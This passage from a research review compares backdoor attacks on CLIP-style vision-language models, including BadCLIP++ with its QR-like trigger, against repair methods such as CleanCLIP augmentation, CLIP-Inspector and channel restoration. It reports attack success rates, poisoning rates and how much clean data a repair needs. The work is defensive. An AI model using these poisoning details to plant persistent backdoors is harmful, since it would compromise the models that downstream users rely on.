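The newest attack, *BadCLIP++* (2026), extends BadCLIP. It uses a small trigger that looks like a QR code and keeps the poisoned model's parameters close to their original values. *BadCLIP++* also proves, under its assumptions, that clean fine-tuning and the backdoor's training push the parameters in similar directions, which would explain why fine-tuning doesn't erase the backdoor. It reports near-perfect attack success with 0.3% of the data poisoned, in tests covering nineteen defenses.

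Recent repair methods mostly change less of the model than earlier ones. Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) write in *Neural Antidote* that existing methods, which mainly fine-tune the whole model, offer only "marginal resistance" to the strongest attacks and often reduce the model's accuracy, especially when clean data is scarce. Their method instead tunes a separate prompt for each class.

*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reconstructs the trigger by searching, for each class, for a perturbation that makes the model choose that class. It treats the most anomalous result as an estimate of the real trigger. The defender adds this estimate to clean images and fine-tunes the model on them with the correct labels. Attack success fell below 10% on CLIP models adapted to a task by prompt tuning. This is also augmentation, but the change is matched to the particular backdoor, as when Singh and colleagues added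 stripes.

Generative models that answer questions about images can also have backdoors. In *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the layers that pass image features to the language model are unusually sensitive to small perturbations in poisoned models. Resetting the most sensitive channels to their pretrained values brought attack success close to zero without augmentation. The method requires the weights from before the poisoned fine-tuning, so it can't help if the poisons were already in the pretraining data.

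### What augmentation adds to a trusted clean set

Augmentation helped most against noise patches. In the three studies that compared CleanCLIP with plain fine-tuning on the same clean data, augmentation lowered the patches' success rate by a further 47 to 89 percentage points. For faint noise, the further reduction was 27 to 89 points. In both later studies, plain fine-tuning was enough against the sample-specific trigger, and augmentation added nothing. Against BadCLIP, augmentation lowered the success rate by a further 3 points in one of these two studies and 26 in the other.

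Plain fine-tuning had almost no effect in Bansal and colleagues' main test but worked much better in later studies, probably because the attackers planted the backdoors differently. In the main test, the poisons were present throughout pretraining. In the later studies, the attacker added them to a finished model by brief fine-tuning, which may leave a shallower backdoor. Tests using a classifier trained on clean images and frozen CLIP features support this explanation. The noise-patch attack still succeeded 89.8% of the time on Bansal and colleagues' pretrained model, but only 0.2% of the time on the model poisoned by fine-tuning that Liang and colleagues tested. Augmentation is therefore likely to matter most when the poisons entered during pretraining.

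The loss of accuracy comes mainly from fine-tuning on a small dataset. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned an unpoisoned CLIP model on 100,000 pairs, accuracy fell from 59.7% to 55.4% whether or not they used augmentation. In Xun and colleagues' averages, augmentation lowered accuracy by about one more point. A user who already plans to fine-tune on clean pairs therefore loses little accuracy by adding augmentation.

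Augmentation doesn't remove the need for a large clean set. After repair with CleanCLIP, the noise patch still worked 53.0% of the time with 10,000 clean pairs, 50.3% with 50,000, and 10.5% with 100,000. If each run lasted the default ten epochs, the larger sets also meant more training steps, which may account for part of the improvement. Faint noise and the warp were much easier to remove, with success rates of 5.9% and 0.2% after repair with 10,000 pairs. The clean pairs can come from a different source than the pretraining data. With two other captioned datasets, average attack success across the four triggers fell to 9.8% and 6.9%, but accuracy dropped from 18.9% to about 15%.

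Someone who needs a classifier for a fixed list of classes may be better off training on labeled images. Bansal and colleagues trained the image encoder on 50,000 labeled ImageNet pictures using the ordinary classification loss. Afterward, each of the four attacks they tested succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, and accuracy was about 41%, more than double the zero-shot figure. They didn't test BadCLIP, which appeared later. Liang and colleagues found that BadCLIP still succeeded 99.1% of the time after training on labeled images, but they trained only a final layer and left the poisoned encoder unchanged.

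The data used for the repair must also contain almost no poison. Verma and colleagues put five poisoned pairs among the 100,000 used for the repair, a tenth of the poisoning rate in the pretraining data. For models pretrained on captions alone, the repairs that preserved accuracy left the backdoor working about 30% to 50% of the time. For the 3-million-pair model pretrained with augmentation, no repair brought that rate below 90%. Pairs scraped from the web are hard to check to that standard. Singh and colleagues found that PAR also works with pictures made by a text-to-image model, which avoids scraping but requires a generator that the defender can trust.
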